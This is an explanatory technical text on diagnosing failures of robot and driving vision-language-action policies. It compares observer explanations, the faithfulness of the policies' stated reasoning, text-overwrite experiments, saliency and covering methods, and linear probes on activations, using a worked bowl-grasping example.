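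The evidence doesn't show what the robot's sensors detected. KITE's object detector found the cup, but it is a separate program that the robot doesn't use. The word "may" marks the suggestion as a guess, but a reader might trust it because it comes straight after two observations that anyone can check. A similar explanation of the bowl failure would lead the engineer to check the camera, although the fault was in the timing.

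Different internal causes can produce the same video, so even a better VLM would have this problem. Suppose 100 indistinguishable recordings show the gripper closing 3 cm short of the bowl. In 60 of them the policy had the wrong position for the bowl, and in the other 40 it had the right position but closed the gripper too early. An observer that sees only these videos can do no better than to blame the position every time, and it would be wrong in 40 cases.

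Human-written reference explanations have the same limitation. If the people who wrote them saw only the videos, they might also have blamed the position in all 100 cases. The observer would then agree with them 100% of the time while being faithful to the policy 60% of the time. Agreement with these references can show that an explanation is correct about what happened on the table, such as the gripper closing before it reached the bowl, but not that the explanation is faithful to the policy.

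Some scores are weak evidence even of correctness. Both Qi and colleagues and Hosseinzadeh and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. In its usual form, the score is

F = 2L / (m + n)

where L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and m and n are the lengths of the texts. Take this reference explanation:

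> The gripper closed short because the policy had the bowl in the wrong place.

| Explanation to score | Shared words in order (L) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "The gripper closed short although the policy had the bowl in the right place." | 12 | 24/28 = 0.86 |
| "It missed since it misjudged where the bowl was." | 2 | 4/23 = 0.17 |

The first explanation scores 0.86 even though it contradicts the reference, while the second scores 0.17 even though it agrees. A language model that compares meanings, like the one Qi and colleagues also used, should avoid this mistake. However, it still compares the explanation with a reference text rather than with the policy.

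Synthetic failures have more reliable references because the researchers know what they changed. In the simulated examples from AHA and Guardian, however, they changed the movements of a scripted robot. Matching those references therefore shows that an observer can recover the change from the images, but not that it would identify what a neural network represented when it failed.

Watching more attempts can rule out some causes. If someone moves the bowl and the gripper still goes to the old place, the policy is probably replaying a path, as in the experiments by Grant and colleagues. If the gripper follows the bowl to each new place but always closes 3 cm short, replay becomes unlikely. But the policy could still be misjudging every position by 3 cm or closing the gripper too early every time, and the two might look the same on video.

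## Explanations the policy states in its own words

Some policies write out what they are about to do. If a robot's gripper closes short of a bowl, an engineer could read the text the policy wrote at that moment instead of guessing the cause from a video.

Researchers call this technique embodied chain of thought. It comes from language models that write intermediate steps before answering. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters. The policy generates a short text from the camera image and the instruction. It then computes ten movements from the image, instruction and text, carries them out, and starts again with a new text. When the instruction is to turn on the stove, the text locates the stove and its knob, gives the arm's position, and ends with the next action, turning the knob.

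In the bowl task, the text before the early closure might read as follows (the wording is made up):

> The gripper is around the rim of the black bowl. Close the gripper and lift the bowl.

An engineer would conclude that the policy had misjudged the bowl's position, but in the example attempt it had the position right.

Still, this text has an advantage over an observer's account because it can affect the movement. The policy generates it before moving and uses it as an input. Trinh and colleagues cite an early test in which a person's feedback corrected a policy's reasoning once per attempt, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. But the policy also uses the image and the instruction directly to produce the movement, so the text can have little effect.

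### Functional and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to describe scenes might improve how a network processes images even if its movements never depend on the descriptions.

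The main example is a self-driving car whose lane is blocked by a fallen tree. The policy writes that the next lane is clear and the line between the lanes is dashed, so the car should change lanes. If this explanation is faithful, those reasons determine the manoeuvre, and the car would go straight on if the tree were not there.

In their formal version, the policy receives an observation o, generates three pieces of text, and then outputs a path a. The first piece, z₁, describes the scene. The second, z₂, justifies a manoeuvre. The third, z₃, is a decision from a fixed list, such as "yield" or "lane keeping". In a faithful policy each piece depends only on the one before it, and the path depends only on the decision. Overwriting a piece must then change the path through the pieces that follow. If someone overwrites the justification with a new one, z′, the condition is

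P(a | do(z₂ = z′), o, z₁) = Σ P(z₃ | z′) · P(a | z₃)

The "do" means that someone forced the value on the policy, and the sum runs over all possible decisions. The left side is the probability of path a after the overwrite. The right side is what that probability would be if the new justification acted only through the decision that follows it.

Suppose someone overwrites the justification with "the lane ahead is clear". After this text, the policy decides to keep its lane 90% of the time and to change lanes 10% of the time. The car drives straight after 98% of decisions to keep the lane and 5% of decisions to change lanes. The condition then requires the car to drive straight in 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 89% of runs. If the car still changes lanes in most runs, the image must be affecting the path without going through the text.

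A real policy could hardly meet this condition literally. "Change lanes" doesn't specify how far the road bends, so the network still needs the image to plot a path. Meeting the condition would also be dangerous, since the car would drive into the tree whenever its text wrongly described the lane as clear. A more realistic standard is that changing the text should shift the movement in the direction the new text implies.

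### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues consider overwriting impractical as a training method, so they check whether the finished text and path fit together.

| What must agree | In the fallen-tree example |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The image shows a tree across the lane and a clear lane beside it |
| Scene description and justification | The need to go around the tree follows from the description |
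| Justification and decision | The policy chooses a lane change |
| Decision and path | The path crosses into the next lane |
| Justification and path | The path goes around the tree, and doesn't cross over only after reaching it |

The text passes only if all five pairs agree. Foutter and colleagues argue that passing is necessary for faithfulness, because if each step really comes from the one before it, a perfect judge will find that the two agree.

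This argument assumes that a faithful policy never makes a mistake between one step and the next, which is unsafe to assume about failures. If the arm lifts because the policy wrongly represents the bowl as grasped, a text that gives this reason is faithful but fails the first check. For a failure report, the first check therefore tests whether the text is correct about the event.

Passing all five checks also does not prove that the stated reason led to the action, as Foutter and colleagues acknowledge. A policy could compute the path from the image alone and separately generate a text that fits it. For example, the car might change lanes because the policy learned to follow the car in front, while the text gives the tree as the reason.

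### What training for consistency achieved

Foutter and colleagues first studied Alpamayo, a family of driving policies that NVIDIA trained on annotated demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. They compared the versions from before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving samples. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene, and the researchers measured how far each predicted path was from the recorded one.

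After reinforcement learning, the paths often improved even when the text did not, and sometimes when it got worse. Steering improved most reliably where the text had also improved, so the two may be connected. These results are consistent with the path partly bypassing the text, but also with the policy having become better at turning the same text into a path.

They then trained a model called Pinocchio to carry out the five checks, using 40,000 examples labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these examples contained deliberately added contradictions. Gemini had agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the check. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 0.87.

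Finally, they trained their own driving policy on scenes from the United States, with Pinocchio's scores as part of the reward. They tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, with Gemini as the judge.

| Reward during reinforcement learning | Passed all five checks | Description fits image | Path fits justification | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% | 47% higher |
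| Path accuracy only | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | Baseline |
| Similarity to expert reasoning | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% | 3% higher |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% | 4% higher |

The paper reports gains of 4% and 18%, which are the percentage-point differences between the last row and the two above it in the share of texts that passed all five checks. Gemini both judged consistency and labelled Pinocchio's training data, so the policy may partly have learned what Gemini tends to accept. Even the best version failed at least one check in almost four out of ten cases.

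The remaining headline figure, 1.6 times the responsiveness of Alpamayo, comes from 66 scenes that Gemini had edited to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The policy trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both text and path in 7.6% of scenes, and Alpamayo did so in 4.6%. With one response per scene, that is about five scenes compared with three, which is too few to establish a difference.

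The Pinocchio-trained policy's text responded to the hazard in 18.2% of scenes, and its path responded in 31.8%. If the two were unrelated, both would still respond in about 5.8% of scenes (0.182 × 0.318), not far below the observed 7.6%.

Foutter and colleagues present these edited scenes as a direct test of causality, but adding a hazard to the image can change the text and the path separately, without either affecting the other. Testing the formal condition requires changing the text while keeping the image fixed, which they did not do with the policy they trained. They also scored only predicted paths, so they did not test how the policy handles the results of its own driving.

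### Experiments that rewrite the reasoning

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that change in *VLADriveBench*, and their results show how misleading consistency can be. They replaced the text of three driving policies in a simulator. As a control, they reinserted each policy's own text using the same procedure, which changed nothing.

One of the policies, ORION, seemed the most faithful at first. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its driving in 74 to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Nguyen and colleagues then took a text that ORION had generated before braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The text shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated over and over shortened it by 0.85 m.

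ORION's text therefore affects its driving, but not through its meaning. Deleting the text would have shown only that it has an effect, so a good test also needs scrambled text as a control to check whether the meaning matters.

Close to a crossing pedestrian, Alpamayo 1.5's text matched its driving in only 47% of cases, compared with 92% for ORION. This was partly because the car had already slowed to a crawl while the text still called for braking. But when Nguyen and colleagues inserted text describing a car ahead on a road that was empty, Alpamayo braked, and after 5.9 seconds it had covered 20 m less than usual. Text calling for acceleration made it plan a slightly longer path. On another road, it got stuck in all four trials because its text described obstacles that weren't there. With the acceleration text inserted, it finished every time.

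The simulator's images differ from Alpamayo's training data, so the model may have relied more on the text than it would on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the measured effects as upper limits. An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, reacted three to five times less. The researchers credit reinforcement learning for the improvement, although version 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data.

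Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also found that Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its text. In one scene it was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text mentioned the green light for traffic going straight, and it planned to accelerate. When the researchers substituted text about the yellow arrow, it planned to stop. They then built a monitor called TRUST, which predicts whether the text will be correct while the policy is still writing it, and steers the wording if not. On 300 difficult drives, TRUST cut the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, the reduction was small and not statistically significant.

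Such tests are necessary even for a model that can answer questions about causes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu and Rao (2026) asked 13 models about the causal structure of driving scenes and found no correlation between the accuracy of the models' answers and the accuracy of their predicted paths.

### The same tests on a robot arm

The results for DeepThinkVLA matter most for the bowl failure, because this model controls an arm and its text often includes false claims about grasping. In one case, the robot was holding a moka pot according to the text, but the gripper was empty. Karnik and colleagues used TRUST to raise the share of correct claims about grasping from 69% to 90%. The robot's success rate stayed about the same, at 78.9% without TRUST and 78.3% with it, over 1,509 attempts on a harder version of LIBERO.

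They then replaced or deleted the text in 100 attempts.

| Text given to DeepThinkVLA | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Corrected reasoning | 89% |
| Claims about grasping reversed | 87% |
| Object names changed | 87% |
| Claims about positions reversed | 88% |
| Stated action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

None of the differences was significant, though a test of this size could miss an effect of up to about ten percentage points. The edits did change the gripper's commands, which differed from the originals in 27% of cases when the claims about grasping were reversed, but also in 22% of cases with gibberish.

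Karnik and colleagues also compared stated intentions with the gripper's movements. After a stated intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the other way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in 76.1%. The 76.1% may overstate the mismatch, since "grasp the bowl" could refer to a movement that comes several texts later, when the arm reaches the bowl. The mismatch is harder to excuse for stated releases, after which the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%.

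Trinh and colleagues tested the same policy and found a large effect. They used ten LIBERO tasks that all start from the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from language. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, and ran 600 attempts for each combination.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects swapped | 76.5% |
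| Objects swapped | Generated from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Correct | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, and all ten tasks improved. The reasoning was the only input that named the right object, so its content must have affected the robot's movements. Success was still 38 points below normal, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points.

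The two studies conflict less than they appear to. When Karnik and colleagues edited the text, the policy still had a correct instruction and could see the scene. Trinh and colleagues found that swapping the objects in the reasoning alone lowered performance by about 20 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3 to 6 points on LIBERO's other tasks, where the scene provides more information about what to do. DeepThinkVLA seems to rely on its text mainly when nothing else identifies the target.

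This policy's stated reasoning is some evidence of which object it was pursuing, but weak evidence of why the gripper closed. People could reverse claims such as "the gripper is around the rim" without measurably changing the outcome.

Other policies may differ. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the instruction and the reasoning named different tasks. The robot completed the task in the reasoning 94% of the time and never the one in the instruction. Engineers would therefore have to run such a test on each policy before trusting its text. The test is fairly easy because they can read and edit the text directly, whereas to overwrite activations they would first have to find the right directions.

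### Progress, events and uncertainty in LM-X

A policy can also report on itself in numbers. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to output three signals along with its movements. They used more than 20,000 hours of robot recordings, including over 1,000 hours of failed attempts that give the policy examples of missed grasps and stalls.

The progress signal estimates how close the attempt is to success. During training, each remaining step counts as −1, and a failed attempt gets a large extra penalty, C. If C is 500, for example, the correct value forty steps before the end is −40 for an attempt that succeeds and −540 for one that fails. The signal should rise towards zero as the task advances and fall when something goes wrong.

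The event signal predicts the movements up to the next meaningful change, such as the gripper closing on an object. It covers up to 60 steps, while the policy plans its actual movements 30 steps at a time. The uncertainty signal estimates the likely size of the error in the planned movements.

Lou and colleagues describe these signals as part of the control computation rather than descriptions added afterwards. This is more true of some signals than others.

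| Signal | Does it feed the action expert? |
|---|---|
| Progress | Yes |
| Next event | In three of the seven tasks on real robots |
| Uncertainty | No, the action expert produces it as an extra output |

For the other four tasks, the researchers omitted the event input because the robot did better without it on validation data. Even where they kept it, the action expert receives the activations used to make the event prediction, not the predicted movements a person would look at. The action expert also receives the backbone's activations directly, so it could learn to ignore both signals.

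The best evidence for the signals comes from a smaller experiment on five simulated tasks. A policy trained only on movements succeeded in 63.6% of attempts. Adding the three signals late in training raised this to 72.8%, and including them from the start raised it to 79.6%. Each figure comes from a single training run. In the terms used by Foutter and colleagues, this suggests that the signals are functional. Testing whether they are faithful would require overwriting the progress value or the event activations and checking whether the movements change to match. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are still missing and that the signals might follow superficial cues, such as whether the robot's hand is visible.

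With that caveat, the signals could help an engineer choose what to check first after the bowl failure. If the predicted event ended with the gripper closing at the bowl's rim, but the planned movements closed it 3 cm short, the engineer would check the timing first. If the predicted event also ended 3 cm short, the engineer might start with the bowl's position. Lou and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for telling a wrong subgoal from poor execution, but they call the results hypotheses that need to be tested with intervention experiments.

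The uncertainty signal may give little information about this failure, because a policy can close the gripper too early without being uncertain. Lou and colleagues warn that low uncertainty doesn't mean the movement is right. Across the seven tasks, a sudden rise in uncertainty did give an average of 1.5 seconds' warning before the failure began, at a setting that also raised a false alarm in 10% of successful attempts.

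Progress might be more useful after the miss. In a sorting task, it fell as soon as the robot turned away from an object without having grasped it, but it also fell when both grippers left the camera's view. The engineer would therefore need to compare progress with the video. If progress kept rising while the empty gripper lifted in plain view, the policy had probably treated the grasp as successful.

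## Tracing a wrong action to parts of the camera image

Some policies output no reasons for their movements, and even when they do, those reasons may have had little effect on the movements. An engineer can still test which parts of the camera image a movement depended on, a method called attribution. The result is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image in which the brightest regions influenced the action most. For the bowl failure, a saliency map could show whether the early closing command depended on the bowl, the plate or something in the background.

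### Gradients, attention weights and covering

A gradient measures how much an output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Suppose the closing command were 0.1 times the brightness of a bowl pixel plus 0.7 times the brightness of a plate pixel. The gradients would then be 0.1 and 0.7, and the plate pixel would be brighter on the map. Calculating gradients takes little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives them for every pixel. However, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the changes a gradient describes may have no physical meaning. They tend to lead towards images that no camera would record, and the maps can be hard to interpret.

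Attention weights take even less extra computation, because the network already computes them. Each weight sets how much a layer draws on the vector at one position when it updates the vector at another. A map can show how much weight the action positions give to each image patch. It can also include the weights on the words of the instruction, which is useful if a policy seems to ignore the instruction. Each layer has several sets of weights, so researchers have to select or combine them. For example, they can use only the last layer, add up all layers, or multiply the layers together to follow information through the network. A large weight means that a lot of information flows from a patch, but the action may not depend on that information.

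The most direct method is to cover or replace part of the image, run the policy again, and measure how the action changes. Each change to the image requires another run. The choice of replacement also affects the result, because a grey square placed over a bowl hides the bowl but adds edges and a colour that weren't there before. To avoid this, Greydanus and colleagues blurred each region instead.

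### Covering parts of the bowl scene

The table uses invented numbers to apply this method to the frame in which the closing command first appeared. The closing command runs from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), and the other output is the hand's sideways movement. The score is the squared change from the uncovered image.

| Region covered | Closing command | Score | Sideways movement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
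| None | 0.90 | | 2.0 cm | |
| Bowl | 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.4 cm | 2.56 |
| Plate | 0.20 | 0.49 | 1.9 cm | 0.01 |
| Gripper | 0.60 | 0.09 | 1.5 cm | 0.25 |
| Wall | 0.88 | 0.0004 | 2.0 cm | 0 |

The sideways movement depended mostly on the bowl, but the closing command depended mostly on the plate. This could happen if the plate was always in the same place in the demonstrations, so that the gripper always closed when the plate reached a certain part of the image.

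A single map for the whole action would hide the fact that the plate scores higher than the bowl for the gripper command. Adding each object's sideways and gripper scores gives 2.56 for the bowl and 0.50 for the plate. These totals also depend on the units. If sideways movement were measured in metres, its scores would be 10,000 times smaller and the plate would rank first. To explain an early closure, an engineer should therefore make a map for the gripper command alone.

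Covering one region at a time can also miss a cause. If the plate and its shadow were each enough to trigger the closing command, covering only one would not change the command. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (2026) avoids this by starting with an empty road and adding one object at a time. If two cars would each force a stop, adding either one alone shows its effect. This method is harder to use with a robot arm, because the bowl task makes little sense on an empty table.

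### What early saliency maps got wrong

Greydanus and colleagues made some of the best-known maps of this kind, for networks that play Atari video games. Before a winning shot in Pong, the map highlighted the network's own paddle and hardly any of the ball. The researchers took this as evidence that the network had learned a fixed sequence of moves that beat one predictable opponent. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) later collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of game-playing networks. Only three had further experimental evidence. They also tested a popular claim about Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Maps had highlighted a gap in the wall, which suggested that the network aimed at such gaps. But when Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall or shifted it sideways, the highlighting did not reliably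 follow the gap.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. The test replaces the trained weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, which should change a useful map. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), maps from two gradient methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights. A map like this might outline the bowl neatly just because the bowl has sharp edges. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task and the images, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version.

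Researchers still use the randomisation test on new methods, but recent work on robots and cars relies more on interventions. To test a map, researchers remove or change the object it highlights and check whether the action changes by more than it would by chance.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, tested whether attention weights identify the objects that affect a driving policy's plan, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes. The policy, PlanT 2.0, receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, so they could delete one object and leave everything else unchanged. Because even reordering the list changed the plan slightly, they counted an object as relevant only if deleting it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 m/s or the planned path by more than 1.5 m on average. Reordering alone almost never caused changes that large.

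At its most sensitive setting, attention found the relevant object in 98.3% of cases on straight single-lane roads. When two objects were relevant, it found fewer than half of them. False alarms were common. At the most selective setting, when attention picked out a single object, that object was relevant in only 28% of cases on straight single-lane roads and in about half at intersections. Some of the objects counted as false alarms may have had a real effect that was too small to count. Attention tended to highlight the car directly ahead, probably because PlanT learned from an expert program that sets its speed based on that car. In one scene, it highlighted a car leaving the intersection and missed another that was crossing the policy's path.

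### ISS and NMR

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, developed a covering method for robot arms. Their interventional significance score (ISS) covers many regions at once in random combinations:

1. Run the policy on the original images and record the action, a.
2. Divide each image into a 7 × 7 grid and choose at random which cells to keep. Blur the rest.
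3. Run the policy on the blurred images and calculate the squared difference between the new action and a.
4. Add this difference to the score of every region that was blurred.
5. Repeat with 100 random masks and divide by the number of times a region should have been blurred.

As a formula, the score of region i is

ISS(i) = 1 / (N(1 − p)) · Σ (1 − mᵢₖ) · ‖aₖ − a‖²

where N is the number of masks, p is the chance of keeping a cell, aₖ is the action under mask k, and mᵢₖ is 1 if that mask keeps region i and 0 if it blurs it. If one mask blurs the plate together with a patch of wall, both get the same score for that mask. Other masks blur the wall without the plate, so the plate ends up with the higher average. The wall's score doesn't fall to zero, which means that only the ranking of regions is informative.

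Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.3. By their formula, a typical mask then blurs about 70% of the image, although their comparison of settings calls p the masking ratio, which suggests about 30%. If the formula is right, ISS measures how much a region matters when most of the image is already blurred, which may differ from how much it mattered in the actual frame.

The squared difference stands in for a more general measure, the divergence between the policy's action probabilities with and without the region. The two are proportional if the policy has one preferred movement with a fixed spread around it. Zhang and colleagues warn that ISS can fail when several movements are plausible. For example, a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side might switch sides because of a small blur, which would give an unimportant region a high score.

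The second measure, the nuisance mass ratio (NMR), is the share of a map's highest-scoring pixels that are irrelevant to the task. A simulator labels each pixel as part of the robot, something the task needs (such as the objects and the table), or irrelevant. If 29% of the highest-scoring pixels are on the background, the NMR is 0.29.

Zhang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on the trained tasks and 24% on the new ones. Across all 41 tasks and five random seeds, a higher NMR went with a lower success rate (r = −0.77, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

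This correlation is strong, but it doesn't quite show that NMR predicts performance in new conditions. The 41 tasks mix trained and new ones, so part of the correlation could arise because trained tasks have both a lower NMR and more successes. A correlation within the new tasks alone would be better evidence. It is also the strongest of five correlations that the researchers calculated with different cut-offs for "highest-scoring". And some tasks may be harder for reasons that also affect NMR, such as small objects that leave more background in view.

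The experiments compared ISS with two maps that take less compute, one based on attention weights and one on the length of each patch's vector. One test altered irrelevant regions to check whether each map changed more when the action changed more. Another added noise to those regions to check whether each map stayed the same.

| Map | Correlation between map change and action change | Similarity of map after noise (1 = identical) |
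|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.64 to 0.78 | 0.995 |
| Attention weights | 0.49 to 0.64 | 0.959 |
| Vector length | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.999 |

ISS had an advantage in the first test because it is calculated from changes in the action. The attention weights and vector lengths came from the vision encoder, before the policy had combined the images with the instruction, so the comparison provides little evidence about attention in the later layers. It also included no gradient method.

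With 100 masks, ISS takes 5.18 seconds per step, compared with 0.079 seconds for a normal run of the policy. ISS is therefore too slow to use while the robot moves, but fast enough to examine a few frames around the start of the failure. On a real robot, someone would need to label the irrelevant regions to calculate NMR.

NMR might not flag the bowl failure. The plate is part of the task, so a policy that closes its gripper because of the plate would count as using relevant evidence. An engineer would need to look at the map itself.

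### Removing objects from driving scenes

Blurring makes an image look unnatural, which can itself change the action. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, instead used an image generator to remove one object at a time and fill the gap with plausible background. They edited 210 real street scenes this way and gave about 3,000 edited images to the driving policy Alpamayo 1. For each image, they measured the average distance between the paths the policy planned with and without the object.

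| Object removed | Number of objects | Average shift of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Traffic lights had a large effect for their size. Among the 119 lights whose colour a program could identify, removing a red one shifted the path by 0.76 m and removing a green one by 0.23 m.

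The results for individual objects are much less reliable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only about 40% of the objects in a scene's top three stayed there. In one scene, the most influential object was something the detector had labelled a tennis racket. Larger objects also tended to cause larger shifts, perhaps partly because removing them changes more of the image. Repainting equally large patches of empty road would show how much of the shift comes from the editing. The test conditions were unusual for the policy, which received a single still image from the front camera while the other cameras were blacked out.

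An object that strongly influences the policy's path doesn't necessarily cause its errors. Removing an object brought the policy's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases, and the size of the shift was almost unrelated to whether the path improved.

The same kind of edit can test a policy's stated reasons. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the policy's text names as important, then checks whether the text and the path change. It compares the change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras. This comparison would be useful for robot arms too, since Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which VLAs continued much the same movements with all images covered. A saliency map may have a brightest region even when the policy is replaying a path and no region matters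 much.

### What a map adds to a failure report

With the invented numbers from the bowl scene, the engineer's report could include this entry:

> Covering the plate at step 61 lowered the closing command from 0.90 to 0.20, while covering the bowl lowered it only to 0.85. The early closing command therefore depended much more on the plate than on the bowl. I suggest moving the plate and checking whether the gripper closes at a different point.

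An observer could not establish this from the video. The entry also gives the engineer something to test on the real table, as Atrey and colleagues recommend. If moving the plate changes the timing, the engineer could record demonstrations with the plate in more places.

The map doesn't show how the policy used the plate. The same map could result if the policy mistook the rim of the plate for the bowl, used the plate to estimate how close the hand was, or had learned to close the hand whenever a white disc reached a certain part of the image. The map also doesn't show what the policy had decided, for instance whether it was closing the hand to grasp the bowl or already represented the bowl as grasped.

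Panda and colleagues looked for the identities of the removed objects in Alpamayo 1's activations using the logit lens, which translates a language model's activations into words from its vocabulary. Removing an object hardly changed the probability of its name, and removing a bus raised it. They concluded that the image activations encode the layout of the scene rather than the names of objects, so reading them requires tools made for this kind of policy.

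## Reading known facts from the policy's activations with probes

One such tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a chosen fact, or concept, from a policy's activations without changing the policy. For the bowl failure, an engineer could train one probe for "gripper near the bowl" and another for "gripper closes next", then check what each probe output when the gripper closed.

### Training a probe

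1. **Choose the concepts.** A state concept describes the situation ("the bowl is grasped"), and a decision concept describes the coming action ("the gripper closes next"). Someone must be able to check each one.
2. **Label the frames.** In a simulator, a program can check positions and contacts at every step. On a physical robot, the labels have to come from sensors. Ahmed and colleagues used the arm's movements, joint sensors in the hand, and outlines of the objects in the camera images. They left a label blank if a measurement error could have flipped it, and found no wrong labels in 30 demonstrations.
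3. **Record the activations.** The engineer runs the policy and saves the vector at the chosen layer and position, together with the labels for the same step.
4. **Fit the classifier.** Training adjusts one weight per coordinate until the probe's answers match the labels.
5. **Test it on new attempts.** All the frames of an attempt must go into either the training set or the test set. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe that has seen one of them can get the next one right from memory.

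The usual probe is linear:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the activation, w holds the weights, and b is a constant. The product w · h measures the activation along the direction w, as in the superposition example. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so p is the estimated probability that the concept is true.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, and the probe for "gripper near the bowl" currently had w = (4, −2) and b = −1. For a frame with h = (1.0, 0.5), the sum is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which gives p = 0.88. For a frame with h = (0.2, 0.6), the sum is 0.8 − 1.2 − 1 = −1.4, which gives p = 0.20. If the gripper was in fact near the bowl in the second frame, training corrects the weights:

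w ← w + η(y − p)h and b ← b + η(y − p)

The label y is 1 if the concept is true and 0 if it is false, and η sets the size of the correction. With η = 1, the new weights are about (4.16, −1.52), b is about −0.20, and p for this frame rises from 0.20 to 0.43. Training repeats this update over many frames, usually with much smaller corrections.

Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher value to a random frame where the concept is true than to one where it is false. If two true frames get 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the true frame scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. So does giving every frame the same low score, even though always predicting "no" is highly accurate when the concept is rare.

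A larger classifier might learn to compute the concept from raw information in the activations, and its score would then reflect the classifier more than the policy. A linear probe is less prone to this because it can only detect a concept as a direction in the activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues mathematically that an ideal policy representation would let linear probes read several physical quantities at once. Researchers still need to test, for each concept, whether a real policy comes close to this ideal.

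### Choosing the layer and position

A middle layer is a reasonable place to start probing. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) probed a policy layer by layer and found that the visual information most important for action often peaked well before the final layers. For some concepts, the choice of layer hardly matters. On a physical robot running π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues got median AUROCs between 0.988 and 0.999 at all three layers they tried.

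Where to probe depends on the concept. Ahmed and colleagues read a decision at the position that produces that part of the movement. For OpenVLA's gripper, this would be the last of the seven action "words". In π0.5, they could also read the next action at the last word of the instruction, before the action expert had run, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. An engineer could therefore check whether the gripper's early closure was already predictable from the backbone's activations.

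If the policy has an action expert, the engineer also has to choose whether to probe the expert or the backbone. According to *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the target object's position can be read more accurately from the backbone, because the expert receives it only through the backbone. Grant and colleagues found that a classifier could identify the task goal with up to 76.4% accuracy from π0.5's backbone and 66.4% from its expert. In SmolVLA, the expert was the better source for the physical state of the scene. In LingBot-VLA, a linear probe on the backbone recovered only 7 of 21 concepts, so Ahmed and colleagues read the expert instead. For the bowl failure, it would make sense to test both, starting with the backbone for the bowl's position and the expert for the closing command.

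### Why averaging over positions can lose the action

Many studies average the vectors over all positions, because one vector per frame is much easier to store and process. Averaging can remove information about when an action happens. Suppose a policy plans four movements, and one coordinate is 1 at each position where the gripper should be closed. The values (0, 0, 1, 1) mean that the gripper closes halfway through, and (1, 1, 0, 0) mean that it opens halfway through. Both average to 0.5, so no probe given only the average of that coordinate could tell them apart.

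Grant and colleagues showed how much a policy can depend on these differences. They compressed and rebuilt the activations of π0.5's action expert, then put the results back into the policy while it controlled a simulated robot. The policy normally succeeded in 89.9% of attempts. It succeeded in 81.3% when they rebuilt each of the 50 action positions separately, but in only 3.3% when they averaged the positions first and put the same vector back at each one. The rebuilt activations still had an R² above 0.95 (1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always using the average), so the small part that was missing contained what the robot needed to act.

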